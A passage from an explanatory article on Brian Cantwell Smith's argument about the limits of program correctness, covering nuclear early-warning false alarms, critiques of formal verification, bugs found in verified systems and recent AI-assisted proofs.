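Smith thought a simulated war was no substitute for testing in real conditions, since it tests a program only against the model its designers already had. Engineers could go a little further by replaying recorded radar signals, but nobody has a recording of a full-scale attack. Testing on a live system is also risky, as in 1979, when a NORAD test caused a false warning. NORAD then built a separate test facility, which was safer but further from the real conditions that make live testing valuable.

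Smith told the physicians in Budapest that we should be uneasy about any plan that allows only seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe, whether a computer or a person makes the decision. People also reason from partial models, and they need time to notice that something doesn't fit. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

He did not say how. One proposal, which the National Security Archive mentions, is to take the land-based Minuteman missiles off high alert so that nobody could launch them almost instantly on a false warning. Extra time would probably have helped in all three of Smith's cases, because contradictory evidence kept arriving. But missiles that cannot be launched quickly are easier to destroy on the ground, and each side would want to know that the other had slowed down too. Smith's argument about models gives a reason to want more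 time, but it cannot show how much vulnerability a government should accept to get it.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union responded to the fear of a surprise attack by developing Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could let a few officers in a bunker launch the missiles if nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership was out of contact. Such a system does not have to act on the first radar warning, but it must still detect the explosions and the loss of contact correctly, and very few people would be in a position to correct an error.

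### Correct, reliable and responsible

Smith noticed that people rarely ask one another to be correct in the way they ask computers to be. He imagined a soldier leaving for war with instructions to obey his commander, help his fellow soldiers and do his country honour. No instructions could cover everything the soldier would meet. A soldier who murders civilians can face a court martial even if he was following strict orders, because the army expects him to recognise when an order should not apply.

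On this view, "correct" describes a particular action in a particular situation, while "reliable" describes a person, or perhaps a machine, over time. A reliable person has experience and good judgment, and so tends to act correctly in situations the instructions don't cover. A responsible person also answers for what happens and cannot simply say that they followed instructions. SAC's duty officer acted correctly under his instructions when he alerted the crews on 3 June, but someone still had to ask whether those instructions were good.

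Smith did not rule out, in principle, that engineers could build responsibility into a computer. But people can be responsible without knowing what makes them responsible, so engineers have nothing definite to copy. He thought the AI of 1985 was about as far from full human responsibility "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". Even a responsible computer would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do, because its models would also be partial.

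### Smith's later work on judgment

Smith said in his Budapest talk that computer programs had no common sense. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum proposed to supply it by entering a huge amount of everyday knowledge by hand, which Lenat's Cyc project set out to do. This seems like the natural remedy if the false warning at Thule happened because nobody had programmed the computer to account for the moon.

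Smith criticised the proposal in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991). He argued that a store of explicit statements would not amount to intelligence, because a mind also has to take part in the situation it thinks about, and the meaning of its thoughts depends partly on that situation. Even with a good encyclopedia article on the moon, someone still has to recognise that a particular radar echo comes from the moon.

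The diagram in Smith's 1985 Budapest paper treated the world as already divided into objects that a model could match or miss. *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) argues that dividing it up is itself an achievement. Smith calls this "registration", which means taking the world to contain particular objects with particular properties. The world limits which registrations will work, but it does not supply a finished list of objects. A warning system's task therefore looks harder than it did in the 1985 paper, because its designers must decide what counts as one object, and for how long, before they can ask whether that object is a missile.

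In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), Smith applied these ideas to machine learning. He used "reckoning" for the calculation that computers excel at, and "judgment" for careful thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsibility for one's actions. He thought machine learning had an advantage over hand-written rules because it can work with the detail of the world before anyone has sorted it into categories. But he still counted it as reckoning, because the systems process representations of the world without caring whether they are true. Someone who judges has to care about that and be willing to give up a description that doesn't fit the world.

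AI has advanced so much since 2019 that the mosquito comparison no longer gives a fair idea of what it can do. Better performance alone would not satisfy Smith, because his standard concerns commitment to the world as well as results. A commander can count how often a system is wrong, but it is hard to see what test would show whether it cares about being right. The 1985 emphasis on long experience in real conditions is easier to apply when deciding whether to trust a system, at least where such experience is possible.

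Recent official statements about nuclear launch mostly concern who makes the decision. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that artificial intelligence "should not be in the loop". In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorization law for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. These commitments still allow computers to shape what the decision-makers believe. In 1980 officers could telephone NORAD and ask whether its sensors had detected anything. The writer at the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces warns that if an AI system had produced the assessment on their screens, a call might not have settled the matter, because NORAD's staff might not have known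 how the system had reached it.

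## Influence on debates over software reliability

The documented influence of *The Limits of Correctness* is modest. Two anthologies reprinted it, Ladkin wrote his rebuttal, and Rapaport assigned it in his course on the philosophy of computer science. At least one prominent article adopted Smith's term "relative consistency". But several computer scientists made similar arguments before Smith or at about the same time, so a resemblance to his paper is weak evidence that someone had read it.

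### Borning and Thompson

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, adopts the term "proof of relative consistency". He suggests it as a better name for a proof of correctness and refers readers to Smith for a full discussion. Such a proof would not have helped in the 1960 false alarm, he writes, "if nobody thought about the rising moon".

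The rest of Borning's argument is older than Smith's talk. Some of his research came out of a graduate seminar in autumn 1982, and he presented an early version to the physicians' fourth congress, the year before Smith spoke at the fifth. He also thanks members of CPSR, so the influence may well have been mutual.

Borning treats American and Soviet nuclear forces as a single system, because Soviet forces may go on alert if their sensors detect an American alert. Nobody had ever tested this system with both sides on high alert. He describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had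 mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. An officer could have dismissed any one of these reports, but together they looked like the start of a war.

Borning also gives an example of sound arithmetic applied to an incomplete model. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a system that could launch about 50 missiles on a warning from satellites. Garwin calculated that even if 1,000 stray signals a minute reached the missiles, the risk that one would match the coded order to fire would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the calculation but objects that it ignores everything else that might go wrong. For example, the system would act on one kind of sensor, whereas existing procedures required two.

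Henry Thompson's undated article *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, written with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility, reaches nearly the same conclusion as Smith without naming him. Thompson argues that even if software met its specification and ran on reliable hardware, the system would still fail because nobody can list every situation in advance. His everyday example is a billing program that correctly calculates that a customer owes nothing and sends a bill for £0.00. He also uses the examples of the moonrise and the 1965 power failure, which appear together in CPSR's 1984 assessment, so the two groups may have shared material.

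Thompson goes further than Smith, saying that reliable automatic launch on warning is impossible "not now, not in five years, not ever". His argument does show that designers cannot guarantee in advance that such a system will be reliable. But human officers cannot foresee everything either, so by the same argument their reliability cannot be guaranteed, and the case for keeping them has to rest on their being better at noticing the unexpected.

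### Parnas and the dispute over SDI

On 28 June 1985, the day the Budapest congress opened, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the SDI organisation on computing. He submitted eight short essays with his resignation, which were later published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985). The timing makes it unlikely that he or Smith drew on the other's finished text. Parnas had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and had no general objection to defence work, which made him a difficult opponent for SDI's supporters.

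He began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer slightly increases the load on a beam, the beam bends slightly more, so a few tests reveal a lot about the loads in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and two nearly identical inputs can produce completely different behaviour. Programmers cope by trial and error, correcting faults as users find them.

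The Strategic Defense Initiative's designers did not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, or which of their own computers and communication links would survive an attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions, and a war would be over before anyone could repair the program.

Parnas devoted one essay to program verification. He had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure. He also pointed out that SDI had no specification to verify against, and that even if somebody wrote one, nobody could prove that a program satisfying it would do what people expected. This last objection is Smith's central point, though Parnas treats it as one difficulty among several.

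He also considers an enemy who can change the facts that the software relies on. The moon resembled a missile by accident, but a Soviet engineer who learned the assumptions behind the American software would have had every reason to make them false. This makes it considerably harder to fit a model to the world for a missile defence than for most other systems.

SDI's defenders had a serious reply. The Eastport Study Group, which the Defense Department commissioned, agreed that software was the main problem but recommended a decentralised system instead of a tightly coordinated one. Borning, drawing on a later article by Parnas, answers that a battle station working on its own would have to do everything the whole system was supposed to do. The stations would also still affect one another, because they would need to share data to track warheads and tell them from decoys, and one station's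 kills would create noise for another's sensors.

Decentralisation would probably have limited the damage from a single failure, but the designers would still not have known what Soviet decoys looked like or had a realistic test. Parnas reported that others privately agreed with him that the software could not be built, but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. He questioned whether that was honest, and thought the Defense Department was bad at choosing research anyway.

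### Two objections to the proofs themselves

Smith's argument holds even if the proof is flawless and the computer runs perfectly. Two other well-known criticisms of verification are each aimed at one of these assumptions.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, put it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other work, not because they have checked a long chain of formal steps. This process is slow and fallible. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. But the three authors argued that program proofs are so long and dull that nobody would read them, so people would have to accept them "as a pure act of faith".

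Proof-checking software has largely answered this objection, because a program checks each step of the proof and nobody has to read it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof-writing an ideal task for language models. But mathematicians who read a proof also ask whether the theorem is worth proving and whether its definitions are the right ones. A checker cannot judge either, so people still have to discuss the specification in much the way De Millo and his colleagues described.

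In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer questioned the assumption that a real computer satisfies the axioms used in a proof. A proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, which satisfies its axioms by definition. A real computer is a physical object, and only experience can show whether it satisfies them. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what will happen when a computer runs a program.

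In 1989, ten computer scientists replied to Fetzer in an angry letter to *Communications of the ACM*. They thought he had attacked a position that nobody in the field held, since verifiers knew that their proofs were about mathematical models of machines. John Dobson and Brian Randell observed that the public understood verifiers' claims differently from the verifiers themselves. Smith worried that generals and senators would misunderstand the word "correct" in the same way.

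Fetzer's logical point is sound, but its practical importance depends on how well the hardware matches its model. Manufacturers can test chips far more thoroughly than anyone can test a missile warning system. Smith also wrote about a different gap, between the model and the world, and perfect hardware would not have prevented the moonrise alarm. Fetzer evidently thought the two arguments belonged together, since he co-edited the 1993 anthology that reprinted Smith's paper.

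### Zave and Jackson's scheme

In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two specialists in software requirements, gave Smith's gap a precise form. They distinguished between the requirement R, which is what people want to be true in the world, and the specification S, which states what the system must do where it meets the world. Assumptions about the world, W, connect the two. Developers have to show that

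W, S ⊢ R

which means that if W and S are both true, R follows. They also have to show that the program, on a computer that works as expected, satisfies S. A proof of correctness covers only this last step.

The moonrise shows how the parts fit together, although nobody in 1960 wrote the system down this way. In a simplified version:

- R: the system raises an alarm only when missiles are coming.
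- S: the system raises an alarm when it receives a strong, lasting echo, unless the echo has the pattern of a meteor or an atmospheric effect.
- W: strong, lasting echoes come only from missiles, meteors and atmospheric effects, and the last two always have recognisable patterns.

The requirement R, that the alarm sound only for a missile, follows from W and S. Under the specification S, the alarm sounds only if the echo does not look like a meteor or an atmospheric effect, and W is the assumption that any other echo comes from a missile. A verifier could have proved that the program satisfied S. But the moon also returned a strong, lasting echo, so W was false, and R failed.

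The scheme helps because it states W as a sentence that people can criticise. A reviewer who reads that echoes come "only" from three sources will naturally ask what else is in the sky, a question they might not think of if they saw only S. This partly answers Smith's complaint that his field had no theory of how models relate to the world. Engineers can use the scheme to identify which assumptions need checking and why they matter, but they still need observation and experience to find out whether those assumptions are true.

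### Leveson on accidents

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, reached a conclusion close to Smith's by studying accidents. She argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, where the software does what its developers were told to make it do, but doing so is dangerous. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a likely example. Its software probably mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for contact with the ground and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. As at Thule, a sensor signal had a cause that the designers had not provided for.

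Leveson's evidence comes mostly from fields such as aviation and spaceflight, where teams test their code heavily and catch many programming errors before they can cause an accident, so it applies less to ordinary software. But nuclear command systems are similar in this respect, so her claim is relevant to Smith's main case.

In 2019 Leveson applied this approach to the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. She advised designers to treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisations around it, and to look for dangerous interactions even when every part is working. Designers using her method start with the outcome to avoid, such as a launch on a false warning, and work back to the conditions that could allow it. They have less need for a complete list of objects in the sky, because they can require confirmation from a different kind of sensor even if they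 never think of the moon.

### Bugs in verified systems

Large verified programs now exist, so researchers can check where their faults occur. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

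Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications. The other three were in the verification tools, and two of those could have let incorrect programs pass. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although these protocols are notoriously hard to program and have many bugs in unverified systems.

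Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the software's environment, which Zave and Jackson call W. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed data. Another case fits Fetzer's argument better than Smith's. Code generated from a verified program ran out of memory and crashed because the proof did not cover how much memory the program would need.

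The specification bug in IronFleet resembles Smith's factoring example. Users normally expect such a system to carry out each request once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this guarantee, so the two sides disagreed about what the system was supposed to do.

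The study covers only three research prototypes, but it supports Smith's view of where to expect problems. It also gives some reason for optimism, because the risky assumptions were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code, and the researchers built testing tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs, partly by simulating network and disk faults. Engineers can simulate these faults because they know quite well how networks and disks fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a full-scale missile attack.

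### AI-written proofs

AI has made much larger proofs practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

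The guarantees are narrow. The project derived its specifications from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof concerns one of these entry points. It shows that for every input under 64 megabytes the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor.

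This is a big improvement on fuzz testing, which could only have sampled those inputs. OpenNET reports that the work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, which supports Smith's view that proofs are useful for finding mistakes. But crashing is undesirable in almost any program, so nobody had to decide what each library was for. A library that returned the wrong answer without crashing could still pass, unless the test checked the answer. Claude also proved that a compression program in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. This stronger result was possible because engineers had agreed on the standard long before.

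Smith's objection about scale is therefore much weaker than it was in 1985, even though each of these programs is still far smaller than the proposed SDI system. Proofs are also getting closer to what the machine runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip 2026) describes a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, a processor design that is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. Because the proof covers the finished machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The proof still depends on a model of the processor, and neither project addresses whether a program's model of the outside world is right.

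People who work on verification now often describe the specification as the main difficulty. Kleppmann expects the challenge to shift to the specification as proofs become automatic. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model translate a software toolkit into formal mathematics and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the fixes but, like Smith, deny that such an exercise shows that the code is correct. Their point holds even though their employer sells verification services and so benefits if specifications still need experts.

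AI may also help with the specifications. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's unwritten rules. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. The simplest of the four methods worked best. A model that can work out a program's unwritten rules might also help designers notice the assumptions they have made about the world. A current model would very likely mention the moon if asked what besides a missile could return a radar echo, but people have been writing about the 1960 alarm for decades. A harder test would be whether it could identify a source of false echoes that nobody has yet described.
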